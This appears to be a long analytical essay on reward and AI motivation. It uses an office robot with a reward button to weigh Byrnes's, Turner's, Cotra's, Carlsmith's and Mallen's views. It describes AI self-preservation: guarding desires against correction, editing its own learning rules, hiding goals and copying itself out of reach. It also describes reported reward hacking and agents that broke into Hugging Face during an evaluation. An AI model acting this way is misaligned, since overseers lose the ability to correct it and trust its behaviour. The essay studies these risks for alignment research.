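Byrnes's recipe leaves the office robot wanting the button pressed, but the robot keeps learning, and each action can change what it wants next. Reward corrects the value function only after the robot acts, so whether it comes to want the reward signal depends on whether a robot that wants the button pressed would ever take the action that teaches it to.

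### A wire behind the wall

In an online exchange, Byrnes imagined a big red button on a wall, with a wire running behind the wall to the learner's reward function. He expects a learner that can see the button to want someone to press it, and to seize control of it if possible. He doesn't think the learner will necessarily break open the wall and short the wire, which would have the same effect as holding the button down.

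The robot's learning rule gives the same result. After five rewards at the usual learning rate of 0.5, pressing the button has a value of 0.969. But shorting the wire, which the robot has never tried, has a value near 0, even if the robot knows that it would bring reward.

Suppose the robot accidentally shorts the wire by driving a screw through the plaster while putting up a shelf. The software receives ten rewards of 1 before anyone pulls the screw out, and we can treat these as a single reward of 10. The robot expected no reward, so the prediction error is 10, and the value of shorting the wire rises from 0 to 5.

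| What has happened | Value of shorting the wire | Value of the press |
|---|---|---|
| Five presses, no short | 0 | 0.969 |
| One accidental short, which pays 10 | 5 | 0.969 |
| A deliberate short, which pays 10 | 7.5 | 0.969 |
| Someone disconnects the wire, and a short pays nothing | 3.75 | 0.969 |
| Another short pays nothing | 1.875 | 0.969 |
| A third short pays nothing | 0.938 | 0.969 |

Byrnes calls wireheading an attractor, a state that tends to hold a learner once it gets there, and compares it to addiction. That doesn't settle whether the learner gets there, because when it first considers a short circuit, no short circuit has yet changed the value function that judges the plan.

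How strongly the robot is drawn to the short depends on how much reward the short gives. After a single short, the robot values it more than the press only if the learning rate times the reward is more than the value of the press. At a learning rate of 0.1, a short that gives a reward of 10 reaches a value of 1, equal to that of a fully learned press. If a short gives a reward of 1, like a press, its value never exceeds that of the press, though the robot may still prefer it because it doesn't have to bin a can first.

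Even after the accident, the robot probably wants the joined wires, since it noticed them just before the reward. It would come to value the reward signal more if it discovered several ways of tampering, such as shorting the wire and overwriting the register, and could perceive the signal each time. A high signal is common to all these methods, just as the button press was common to several chores.

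### Substitutes that pay and substitutes that don't

The commenter in this exchange thought the arrangement was too delicate. He argued that a dim learner would enjoy watching videos of the press, a slightly cleverer one would care about the real button, and one cleverer still would notice the wire and follow it to its own reward circuit. He doubted that anyone could stop a learner at exactly the stage where it values the real button.

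Byrnes answered that he had never assumed the learner was ignorant of how the button works. In his example, it understands the button so well that it keeps a drawer of similar ones in the basement for its own projects. He added that he considers himself fairly clever and still doesn't want to take highly addictive drugs.

He gives a separate answer about the video. If the learner watches a video and no reward follows, it will conclude that this isn't the real thing. He compares it to a woman who has always loved jazz but is now clinically depressed. She puts some on, finds that she doesn't enjoy it, and probably won't try again.

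The robot's rule can show this if we give the robot two concepts, "a press" and "on a screen". At first the concept of a press has a value of 0.969 and the screen 0, so the robot values a video as much as a real press. The first unrewarded video gives an error of −0.969, and each concept loses half of that. The press falls to 0.484 and the screen to −0.484, so a video is now worth nothing, but a real press has lost half its value too. The next real press is rewarded, which raises the value of a press to 0.742. If the robot keeps alternating between videos and real presses, the press approaches 1 and the screen −1, so the robot learns to value real presses but not videos.

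This protection works only against substitutes that bring no reward. Shorting the wire does bring reward, so the same rule that lowers the value of the video raises the value of the short. The commenter was right about which way continued learning would move the robot's desires. The press remains the robot's goal because the robot hasn't tried shorting the wire.

The commenter instead attributed people's reluctance to take cocaine to evolution, which he thought had taught them to care about the real world. He expected a learner trained only by its own rewards to drift towards wireheading. He argued that people can't learn from their own mistakes where any mistake is fatal, so their caution there must be innate or come from imitation. Byrnes replied that evolution often works through the reward function. For example, it gave people a fear of heights, which reinforcement learning turns into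 flexible ways of avoiding cliffs. In his view, people who refuse cocaine show that a reinforcement learner needn't want to wirehead.

Human refusals of drugs can't settle this question, because people have both kinds of protection. Someone who turns down cocaine has evolved drives, a family, a job and a lifetime of warnings, whereas the robot produced by Byrnes's recipe has only its desire for the button press.

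### Refusing the first taste

A robot with only one desire can still have a reason not to short the wire. According to Byrnes, a learner that thinks the press is the best thing in the world would see shorting the wire as bad both because it would destroy the button's connection and because it would brainwash the learner into no longer caring about the press.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes calls this kind of refusal, which Hibbard and Turner had also described, "deliberate incomplete exploration". His example is cigarettes, which he has always avoided so as not to get addicted. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses the term "exploration hacking" for something similar, but Byrnes thinks that sounds too negative. Refusing is good for the programmer if the learner's desires are good, and bad if they need correcting.

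Whether the robot shorts the wire can depend on whether it foresees how doing so will change it. Suppose it expects 1,000 more presses over the coming months, worth 969 in total, and has a spare minute in which to short the wire. If it assumes it will go on working for presses as before, it expects to lose nothing by shorting the wire, and a curiosity reward of 0.2 is enough to make it do so. If it foresees that it will spend those months at the wire, it rates that future at about 0 and refuses. With 0.2 to gain and 969 to lose, it should refuse if it thinks there is more than about one chance in 5,000 that the short will change it in this way.

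These sums assume that the robot cares about presses months away, and Byrnes says the argument applies mainly to desires about the distant future. One of his readers gave a case where it fails. A person's quickest way to work goes through a passage with a terrible smell, so they happily wear a mask that filters the air. Their dislike of the smell gives them no reason to preserve the dislike. If the robot feels a pull only when the button is in front of it, like the pigeons with their lit key, it has no reason to protect that pull from change.

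Refusing also doesn't prevent accidents. If the robot has one chance in a thousand each day of shorting the wire by mistake, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 days. A far-sighted robot might therefore stop drilling into walls, or it might stop its desires from changing at all. Byrnes suggests that an AI could hack into itself and lower its learning rate, build a successor with different code for updating desires, or give itself a way to inspect changes and undo them. People can't easily make such changes to themselves because brain surgery is much harder than editing software.

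People can use medicine to do something like editing their own reward function. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks their effect. Byrnes describes this as people editing their reward function to agree with their value function. The robot could do the same by rewriting its reward rule so that a shorted wire gives no reward. It would then be tampering with its reward to avoid wireheading, and its programmers could no longer predict what it will want from the rule they wrote.

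Byrnes still expects most learners to resist changes to their desires, much as a man leading a successful campaign against nuclear war would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. In Byrnes's 2025 dialogue, *Self dialogue do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs*, an optimist cites a possible example, a language model that behaved as if it were trying to stay harmless instead of scoring well under its future reward function.

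Byrnes calls this resistance a very strong default, with exceptions. For example, people are often glad that their desires have changed over the decades, and call it growing wiser. He admits that they may only be making the best of something they couldn't prevent. A reader doubted that the example would apply to very intelligent machines, because ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them. The objection seems fair, since most people have never had the option of protecting their goals from change.

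There may be another reason people resist faking their own rewards. De Font Reaulx proposes that a biological reward signal is evidence about a more basic kind of value, which the mind represents and pursues. If so, raising the signal artificially would be like holding a match under a thermometer to warm the room, and someone who knew they had done it would have reason to ignore the reading. The robot's rule has no such safeguard, so it treats the 10 from the shorted wire like any other 10. An engineer could try to build a learner that discounts rewards it has caused by tampering.

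### Over-sculpting and under-sculpting

Byrnes's 2025 essay treats this as the programmer's choice about how long to let rewards shape a learner's desires. The programmer can't stop the world model from learning without making the learner useless, but might be able to stop or limit changes to the learner's desires.

Over-sculpting is learning that fits the learner's desires too closely to the reward function, including its mistakes. If the reward depends on a person's approval, the learner may come to want to force the person to approve. Byrnes counts wireheading as a special case of over-sculpting. Under-sculpting is learning that stops too early or covers too little, so that the learner's desires go wrong in situations where rewards never corrected them. Either could happen to the office robot, depending on when somebody stops its desires from changing.

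| When the desires stop changing | Video of a press | Press in the room | Shorted wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| After five presses | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0 |
| After many videos and presses | about 0 | about 1 | 0 |
| After one accidental short as well | about 0 | about 1 | 5 |

A robot that stops learning after five presses could end up watching videos all day, while one that stops after the accident will try to get at the wire. Stopping between the two looks ideal only because the table lists every substitute, and a real robot would also meet things nobody had listed. A reader of Byrnes's essay remarked that the terms suggest a happy medium, when a learner can have both problems at once.

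Byrnes thinks the smaller danger of under-sculpting is that the result depends on accidents of history. A learner that locks in its desires keeps whichever ones it acquired first, which may depend on the training environment or even on the random numbers it started from. Over-sculpting is at least easier to reason about, because a programmer can read the reward function and ask what would score highly.

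The larger danger is that the learner's concepts change as it finds out more about the world. Suppose the robot's desire for the press is fixed, and the office replaces the button with a phone app. A learner whose desires still change can find out from the reward whether tapping the screen counts as a press, but this robot has to decide from the concept alone. The problem is worse for an idea such as human flourishing. A person unsure whether some strange future counts as flourishing can consult their own feelings about it, but an AI without human instincts can't. Byrnes suggests that the AI might settle the question almost at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or form new concepts and feel indifferent to them.

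The crudest remedy Byrnes considers is to stop all changes to the learner's desires after a set time. In ordinary machine learning, stopping early often helps because a program learns the simple, real pattern before the noise. Byrnes doubts that the desire we want is the simpler one. He expects a learner to first pick up the wish not to get caught, because people show annoyance when they catch it. Stopping early would work better for the robot and its wire, since the robot learns to value the press long before it experiences a short circuit.

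Another remedy is to insert a desire by hand. The programmer finds the concept in the trained world model, gives it a very high value, and makes sure it can't fade and no other desire can grow nearly as strong. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposed something similar in 2022, and Byrnes wrote his own version in 2023. If the programmer held every desire except the one for the press to at most 0.5, the value of the accidental short would stay at 0.5 instead of reaching 5, and the robot would still prefer a press. Byrnes thinks a learner could remain very capable under such limits, because planning doesn't require desires to change, and the habits that do require it can stay weak. But he has become more pessimistic since 2023, largely because the inserted concept may shift.

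Some researchers hope to find concepts so precise that they can't shift. Byrnes doesn't dismiss this, but he knows of no concept that would stay precise in any future the AI could bring about, be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect the world from other AIs. The press of one particular button is fairly precise, but it would be unsafe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly.

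*Reward button alignment* quotes Nick Bostrom's suggestion in *Superintelligence* to reward an AI with secret number sequences that it can't forge or get by wireheading. Byrnes thinks a brain-like learner could come to value these tokens as it would a button press, but that they would be only marginally better than a button on a wall. They would be harder to steal, but the learner could still tamper with whatever mechanism turns a valid token into reward, and one success could shift its desires to that mechanism.

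Byrnes is most interested in a remedy drawn from human compassion. He imagines an all-powerful being that offers him a worse bargain each day. On the first day, an alien he will never meet would get a speck of dust in its eye, and 100,000 people would be spared HIV. By the tenth day, he could destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens to get his spouse a small bubble tea. He would take the first bargain and refuse the last, though nobody would ever know what he chose. By contrast, an AI that gets rewarded for small, undetected offences would learn to commit worse ones.

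His explanation is that the brain has an innate detector for other people, which responds to faces, voices and touch and trains a second, learned detector. The learned detector also responds to the thought of an absent person, and so can make the thought of their suffering unpleasant. But it changes only when someone is there, so people don't gradually unlearn their concern for friends who are out of sight.

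An engineer could copy this for the robot by letting rewards change its desires only when a camera shows a person at the button. A short circuit behind the wall would then give a reward of 10 without changing the robot's desires, though a cardboard figure in front of the camera might defeat the scheme. One reader thought that at least 1% to 5% of people would keep accepting the being's bargains. Byrnes agreed, and said he uses human kindness only as proof that such motives are possible.

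### What a reflective learner would endorse

Byrnes's recipe removes the rival drives that make addicts wish to be free of their drug. But the reader of *Reward button alignment* who raised the comparison with addicts also worried that a learner might come to want the state of mind that a press produces, or might notice that some presses affect it more strongly than others and seek an effect more extreme than any press could cause.

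Byrnes argues that with continued learning, the AI would soon stop valuing other red buttons. This argument doesn't apply to the state of mind, because a robot that produced that state by writing to its own reward register would get the reward. Byrnes raised a similar case, in which the AI might or might not build its own button and wire it to its reward channel. He said the programmers would need to block its access to the channel, but he doesn't expect such a block to hold against a superintelligence.

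Another reader questions whether a reflective learner would also endorse the things it had come to value as signs of a press, which might include the sight of a person walking towards the button or even gaining knowledge in general. This doubt is harder to answer.

If the robot locked in its earlier values of 0.731 for the can in the bin and 0.969 for the press, and treated both as good in themselves, it would give up three presses to bin four cans. A robot that knew that binning the can was only a means could stop valuing it and still value the press, but Byrnes doubts that the brain always keeps track of which things are only means.

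This doubt remains, because Byrnes's two defences can conflict. He relies on continued learning to remove odd desires, but he also relies on the learner's wish to protect its desires, which he expects to keep it from the wire. A robot that protects its desires too early would also protect its fondness for cans or videos. The same reader imagined a robot that secretly values something else and works faithfully for presses until it can destroy the button. Until then its behaviour would look perfect, so the rewards would not change its value function.

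Byrnes doesn't claim to know what a learner that wanted the press would do with real power. It might force people to press the button, drug them until they wanted to, build a robot to press it, or make more buttons connected to itself. It might also do something irreversible, such as rewriting its own reward function, and then any correction would come too late.

### Byrnes's view in 2026

The twenty posts that Byrnes lists from December 2025 to August 2026 are mostly about language models and the motives a powerful AI would have, and none has reward buttons or wireheading in its title. But the changes he describes are relevant to the robot.

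Byrnes's 2021 idea was to find the concept of reward in the AI's world model and hold its value at neutral. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (January 2026) makes this look harder to carry out. People might not understand an entry in the world model, there may be millions of entries, and they keep changing as the AI learns. A company that keeps pausing its AI to check would also lose ground to a less careful one. Byrnes still thinks reading the world model could be part of a plan.

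The revision also describes how programmers now respond when they dislike what a trained AI does. They switch it off, change the reward function or the training, and try again. In the wire example, someone could disconnect the wire, and after three failed shorts the robot would prefer the press again. Byrnes expects this method to fail once an AI plans well enough to treat the repair as another obstacle. It could hide what it wants or copy itself somewhere out of reach.

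In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), he starts from a powerful brain-like AI that ruthlessly optimizes "its reward function, or at least something vaguely related to its reward function". That wording covers the button press as well as the reward signal. He still believes he could give an AI certain narrow goals if they are concrete or can be checked immediately in the real world. A button press meets both conditions. He also corrects what he calls a subtle mistake in his earlier thinking about ruthlessness.

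He has not resolved how much the learner's desires should change. In the notes, he describes two related dilemmas he is still struggling with, one about the drift of an AI's values and the other about when to update its gut reactions. In a dialogue in the notes, an optimist suggests that if human kindness depends on occasional contact with people who might catch us misbehaving, engineers could perhaps adjust an AI so that its kindness doesn't. A pessimist doubts this and thinks there are deep reasons why learned reactions need that contact with reality.

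## When a learner forms beliefs about its own reward, and whether they become motives

The office robot can short the wire behind the wall by accident while knowing nothing about its own reward. To short it on purpose the first time, it must have a concept of its reward signal, believe that joining two wires would raise the signal, and act because of that belief. A learner can have the concept and the belief without acting on them. Neuroscientists, for example, know a great deal about the brain's reward signals and which electrodes would trigger them, but hardly any want an electrode in their own brain.

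Someone can test for the concept and the belief by asking the robot for predictions. If it expects a 1 in its register after a press, it has a concept of the signal. If it also expects a 1 after a short circuit, it has the belief that could lead it to the wire. These predictions don't show what the robot wants. To find that out, someone has to change the belief, leave everything else alone and watch the robot's next choice. If the robot trusts whatever the person announces each morning, an announcement could change the belief.

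| Announcement | Robot that wants a tidy office | Robot that wants the press | Robot that wants the reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Today I will press the button for cans on the floor" | Bins cans | Drops cans | Drops cans |
| "Today I will press for binned cans as usual, but the button is dead and a switch by the door sends the reward" | Bins cans | Bins cans, to get presses | Goes to the switch |

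A robot will ignore the switch if it has no concept of its reward signal, or if it understands the switch but doesn't care about it, so the tester needs to know the robot's predictions as well as its choice. A robot that goes to the switch may still want the signal only as a means, for instance because it expects somebody to retrain it if its score is low.

### When the beliefs arrive

Turner and Byrnes both considered a learner that finds out about its reward late. Turner's comparison with blue walls in *Reward is not the optimization target* implies that a young learner has little reason to think about reward, and he expected it to develop only a secondary interest in reward later. Byrnes expects a weak wireheading drive by default once the world model includes the learner itself, but he thinks the belief can last for years without producing much desire, as his own knowledge of cocaine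 does.

Other researchers expect the belief to change behaviour soon after a system acquires it. In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra imagined a company, Magma, that trains a very capable model called Alex by rating its work. Alex knows that it is a machine-learning model, how Magma trains it and how its designers think, which Cotra calls situational awareness. She argued that such a model earns the most reward by "playing the training game", which means working out what will be rated highly and doing it, even where the designers would object if they knew.

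In the discussion under the essay, she explained how training would bring this about. Working out which actions earn the most reward is a skill, like writing a sonnet. A model that has the skill earns more by using it, so training strengthens whatever makes the model use it. A commenter thought a model would use the skill to earn reward only if it already wanted reward, and asked why neuroscientists who know about brain stimulation don't wirehead themselves.

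One answer is that a neuroscientist never tries the electrode, so her brain never gets the reward that would strengthen the plan to use it. A model in training may attempt similar tasks thousands of times, and in some attempts it may think about the grader. If those attempts score better, training strengthens that way of thinking. This doesn't apply to a drastic trick that the model has never tried.

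Cotra leaves open what a model that plays the training game ultimately wants. A model that cared only about reward would play it, but so would one that wanted many paperclips in the distant future and worked for reward until it was safe to stop. She predicts that models will act on their beliefs about reward, whatever their reasons.

Cotra thinks a learner will gain self-knowledge, including these beliefs, piecemeal, much as language models learned arithmetic. In a talk, *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, she explained that smaller models knew particular sums common in their training text but couldn't carry a ten, while larger ones do something closer to a general method. If she is right, a learner could have an accurate belief about one grader and none about another, and the robot's answers to prediction questions might be right about the button and wrong about the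 register.

A reader of the essay doubted that there would be strong pressure to use such beliefs. The reader argued that habits that earned good ratings before a model understood its training should keep earning them. Only something odd, such as announcing "opposite day" and rewarding the model for making people sad, would teach it to follow reward itself instead of the things that usually bring it. Cotra answered, much as Finnveden did under Turner's essay, that a model can earn more reward on almost every complicated task by being a little less than forthright. Her answer is convincing for a model whose graders make mistakes it can learn to predict, but less so for a robot with one chore and a careful supervisor.

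### Why reward might be the natural thing to want

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, accepts Turner's point that training with reward doesn't settle what the trained system will want, but still thinks it natural to favour the guess that it will want something close to reward. One reason is that such goals lead to highly rewarded behaviour, especially in a system that understands its situation. Another is that trainers can detect and penalize many other goals by creating situations where pursuing them doesn't lead to reward. For example, they can put a model driven by curiosity somewhere that following its curiosity earns nothing. Tests of this kind can't penalize a model for wanting reward, because they reward the behaviour that such a model would choose.

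Carlsmith's reward-seeker differs from Turner's reward optimizer. The reward-seeker wants reward only within an episode, the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to score well, so it has no direct interest in reward after that. It may also care about any part of the rating process, such as a sensor reading, a person's verdict or a number in a database. A robot that loves button presses would therefore be a reward-seeker in Carlsmith's sense but not a reward optimizer in Turner's. Some of the dispute about whether machines will seek reward is about which parts of the rating process count as "reward".

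Carlsmith's figure of about 25% is instead his estimate of the chance that a capable, goal-directed model trained by ordinary methods would perform well in training largely to gain power later.

He also asks whether a model trained in 2023 would keep wanting a high score by 2023 standards, or would want a high score by whatever standards applied at the time. He thinks the second is more likely, because a model that kept to the 2023 standards in 2024 would lose reward wherever the standards had changed, and training would correct it. This weakens a hope from Byrnes's dialogue, that a robot might care only about how its supervisor would judge by the supervisor's present standards. But training makes this correction only if the standards change.

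In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), Alex Mallen of the AI safety group Redwood Research put these arguments into a single scheme. In it, a motive gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. His example is an agent that writes code and is rewarded with the number of tests the code passes plus a score from a second model, the grader. Suppose there are ten tests, one of them mistaken, so that correct code fails it. The grader gives up to five points, one of them for work that merely looks impressive.

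| What the agent wants | Tests passed | Grader's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that does what the user needs | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Every test to pass | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Every test to pass and the grader to be impressed | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Reward on this task | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Power later, so it must do well in training now | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The reward counts against the motive that the developers intended, but it doesn't favor any of the last three rows over the others. Mallen thinks other influences determine which one the model ends up with. A model can act quickly on a collection of narrow motives, such as wanting tests to pass, but they give it no guidance in an unfamiliar training task. A model that works out what will score well does better there at once, and each time this happens, training pushes the model towards the more general motive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026)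 adds that wanting reward is a simple goal that, unlike a plan to gain power later, doesn't require the model to reason about anything further off.

Mallen also gives reasons for doubt. If developers use only a handful of reward rules, a model may need only one narrow motive for each. He also doubts that capable models will behave in whatever way earns the most reward, because many current ones probably finish training without trying the tricks that would be rewarded. What they learned from human text still shapes what they do.

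One of his examples, an agent that wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards, applies to the robot. If the agent can edit the log without changing the reward that trains it, the edit brings no reward, so training doesn't strengthen the wish for a high number. If it can't edit the log, it can raise the number only by passing tests, so training strengthens the wish along with the habit of passing them. A robot could likewise come to want a high number on a wall display, and its behaviour would look faultless until it learned how to alter the display.

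The robot's learning rule also favours a general motive if the robot has a concept of reward from the beginning. Suppose it does three new chores, each rewarded once with no visible button press, and thinks "this will earn reward" during each one. After the first reward, that idea and the concept of the first chore each have a value of 0.5. During the second chore, the idea already predicts half of the reward, so the idea rises to 0.75 and the second chore gets only 0.25. After the third chore, the idea has a value of 0.875 and the third chore has 0.125.

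So blocking protects a robot that already values its chores but works against one that knew about reward first. A button press that the robot could see would take some of the credit.

### Whether people would plug in

If pleasure stands in for reward, adults have the concept of reward and believe it can be produced directly, since they know that drugs and electrodes can produce pleasant feelings. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether that would motivate them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined an experience machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and he thought we would refuse it because we want more than experiences. In his 1989 version, the person forgets having chosen the machine, so knowing that the experiences are artificial can't spoil the pleasure.

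Most people surveyed are averse to plugging into an experience machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of participants were averse in a 2014 study by Dan Weijers, who gave questionnaires to first-year students, and 71% were in a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. The other 16% and 29% weren't averse, so knowing about a direct route to pleasure doesn't affect everyone in the same way.

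The refusals are also weaker evidence than they look. Nozick's 1974 machine runs for two years at a time, and 9% of those who refused it in Weijers's study said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing". These people refused the machine to avoid feeling bad, so they might care only about how they feel. Others may have refused just because they dislike the idea of tanks and wires. Hindriks and Douven therefore also asked about less disruptive options, including a pill that gives pleasant experiences and a pill that improves how well a person functions.

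De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked undergraduates whether they would leave an experience machine rather than whether they would enter one. They imagined a man telling them that they had been living in the machine and asking whether they wanted to be unplugged. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that the students had no previous exposure to philosophy. Twenty-four students answered each version of the story, and the versions differed in what the man said about life outside.

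| Life outside the machine | Would stay connected | Would unplug |
|---|---|---|
| The student is a prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| No information | 46% | 54% |
| The student is a multimillionaire artist | 50% | 50% |

If people valued real life as highly as Nozick thought, most of the students should have unplugged when they knew nothing bad about the real world, but about half did. De Brigard attributed both his results and Nozick's to status quo bias, a preference for what one already has. He concluded that people's reluctance to enter the machine is not evidence that they value contact with reality.

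His samples were small. With 24 people, the difference between 46% and 50% is one student, and a true figure anywhere from about 30% to 70% could easily produce an even split. Weijers then tried to build a scenario with less bias in either direction, and concluded that the answers were not strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, suggests that aversion to risk may also play a part, and points to users of virtual worlds such as Second Life who find meaning there. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports evidence that expert philosophers are not immune to these biases.

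A preference for the status quo is roughly what one would expect from a learner whose desires come from its own rewards. Everything in a person's present life has had a chance to gain value through experience, while the person knows the alternative only from a description. That would explain why many people stay out of the machine when they are outside it and stay in when they are inside. It is also a reason to treat the surveys as measuring what people want before they have tried the machine, like the robot before its first short circuit. The surveys can't show what people would choose after an hour in the machine, and the case of the woman with the thalamic electrode suggests they might choose differently.

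The surveys are also limited because the machine provides experiences, not the neural signal that trains the brain. At most, they show that many people say on a questionnaire that they would turn down a machine they believe would make them happy.

### Models that have read about reward

A language model reads about reward before anyone rewards it, so it begins reward training with the concept and many of the beliefs that the robot would have to acquire. But it normally sees nothing like a button press. The reward comes after the model has finished a task and changes the strengths of the connections in its network, so during the task the model can only infer how somebody will score it.

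Some models act on such inferences. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that OpenAI's model o3 tried to cheat in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks, and in fewer than 1% on a broader set. In the research tasks, the model could see the code that scored it. The gap suggests that o3 cheated because of what it knew about the scoring, though the two sets also differed in other ways. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating solutions matched what the user intended, it answered no every time.

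A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

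On this account, the agents wanted to learn more about what would earn a high score. An agent that didn't care about its score would have little reason to make that effort. But an agent might study a scorer because it wants reward, because it wants to pass, or because it thinks passing is the job it was given. The 700 agents also aren't 700 independent observations, since they could read one another's messages and a few may have led the rest.

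Motives can also depend on the setting. Mallen cites a model, studied at the AI company Anthropic, that cared about exploiting flaws in coding tasks but behaved as its developers wanted in conversation. Redwood Research judges that the misbehaviour of current systems is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles a motive to do well in training and evaluations. A language model may not have a single set of motives, because it can act on beliefs about graders in one kind of task and ignore them in another.

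### Turner's reply

As reports of cheating models accumulated, people asked Turner whether reward was the optimization target after all. He drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had been wrong, then decided that his 2022 essay had been about something else. In a later essay, he traced the confusion to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which used "reward hacking" for two kinds of behaviour. In what Turner calls reward optimization, an AI tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting its reward function. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended way to score well on the task, such as writing the expected test answers into its program.

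Turner thinks researchers have observed almost nothing but specification gaming. His main evidence is an experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude gradually towards altering its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about one in 4,000, although the function was plainly broken.

A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. A model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" may be using the word loosely to mean doing well, or repeating the way AIs talk in its training text. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. All of these can lead to the same action.

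Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022. One reason is that a model knows about reward before training. It may also have picked up a stereotype that clever AIs always pursue reward, and live up to it. He thinks someone who wanted a model to put reward first could easily make it do so, perhaps just by telling it to. He still predicts that ordinary training won't have this effect unless someone intends it.

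He would count himself wrong if a published result showed a model that, across many kinds of situations, chose getting a higher reward signal without doing the task over doing the task without getting the signal in more than 70% of cases. The model would also have to interfere with the signal or the process that assigns it. He made a further prediction about whether the result would hold up if the model had read nothing about AI, or if other evidence showed that it wasn't imitating a stereotype.

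The distinction is sound, and it matches the one between the button and the signal. A passing test plays much the same role for a coding agent as a button press does for the robot, and an agent may want tests to pass without caring about any number inside its own training. But the 2025 criterion is narrower than the definition in Turner's 2022 essay, which required only a reliable preference for reward over the task. A mistaken test creates this choice, since correct code fails it and wrong code passes. An agent that always wrote the wrong code would give the user a broken program whether or not it interfered with the signal. It would go a long way toward meeting the 2022 definition, but it would meet the 2025 criterion only if it also interfered with the signal.

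The 8 trials in 33,000 are good evidence about one model in one experiment, but weaker evidence about the agents of 2026, which are more capable and, in METR's account, went to great lengths to learn about a scorer. The behavior METR describes doesn't meet Turner's criterion either, because the agents apparently aimed to understand the scorer, and METR doesn't describe them as trying to alter their reward.

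### How far the evidence carries over

Byrnes objects to using such evidence on the grounds that language models get their abilities differently from brains. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (July 2026), he argues that most of what they can do comes from copying human text, and that training by reward refines it. He measures the two contributions by how much each raises a model's chance of solving a problem, counting every doubling as one bit. In his made-up example, imitation raises the success rate from that of random symbols to 0.1%, a gain of 322 bits, and training by reward then raises it to 90%, a gain of about 10 bits. He adds that heavy training by reward should have made models' written reasoning drift away from ordinary language, but it is still fairly readable.

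A commenter replied that bits are a poor measure of what matters, because most of them store facts, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for, while a change of goals might take very few. Byrnes largely agreed, but he argued that models also learn goals through imitation. A model that has learned to continue "I'm cold" with "so I'm gonna put on my coat" will start fetching coats once it has tools. He couldn't say from first principles how quickly training by reward would reduce the decency that a model copies from people, but he considers it a bad sign that a comparatively small amount of such training already causes obvious trouble.

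The evidence from language models is therefore still relevant to reward, despite his argument. If a little training by reward has this much effect on a system built mostly by imitation, one might expect a larger effect on a learner that gets all its desires from reward. But his argument does make it hard to tell where a particular motive came from. A model that talks about its grader may have learned to do so from its rewards, or from human writing about AIs that do the same.

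In *Four LLM loss functions four flavors of LLM misalignment* (August 2026), Byrnes traces each kind of misbehaviour to a kind of training. Imitation produces human vices such as jealousy and spite, and human approval produces flattery. Automatic checkers, such as tests that code must pass, produce ruthless literal-mindedness, which is how he classifies the attack on Hugging Face. Grading by another model produces trickery. Since companies now mix automatic checkers with model graders, he expects a model to guess from the context which it faces and behave accordingly. Such a model would be acting on beliefs about how it is scored, though Byrnes discusses only behaviour and leaves open whether language models have deep motives.

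The comparison with the robot fails in two ways. First, a language model never perceives its reward, so the closest it can come to valuing a press is valuing what it thinks the grader wants. The robot sees each press, and credit assignment can attach value to a press more easily than to a grader's opinion. Second, the robot has a value function that rates its plans, and a belief about reward can direct its planning only if the value function already rates reward highly. A language model may act on such a belief because a character in its training text would have done so, without anything like a value function first rating reward highly.

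The order of learning carries over better from language models to brain-like learners. Turner's argument that early learners have no thoughts of reward to strengthen and Byrnes's argument that older concepts keep the credit for reward both depend on the learner valuing other things before it understands its reward. Language models reverse this order, and so would a brain-like learner that watched a video lecture on reinforcement learning before its first button press.
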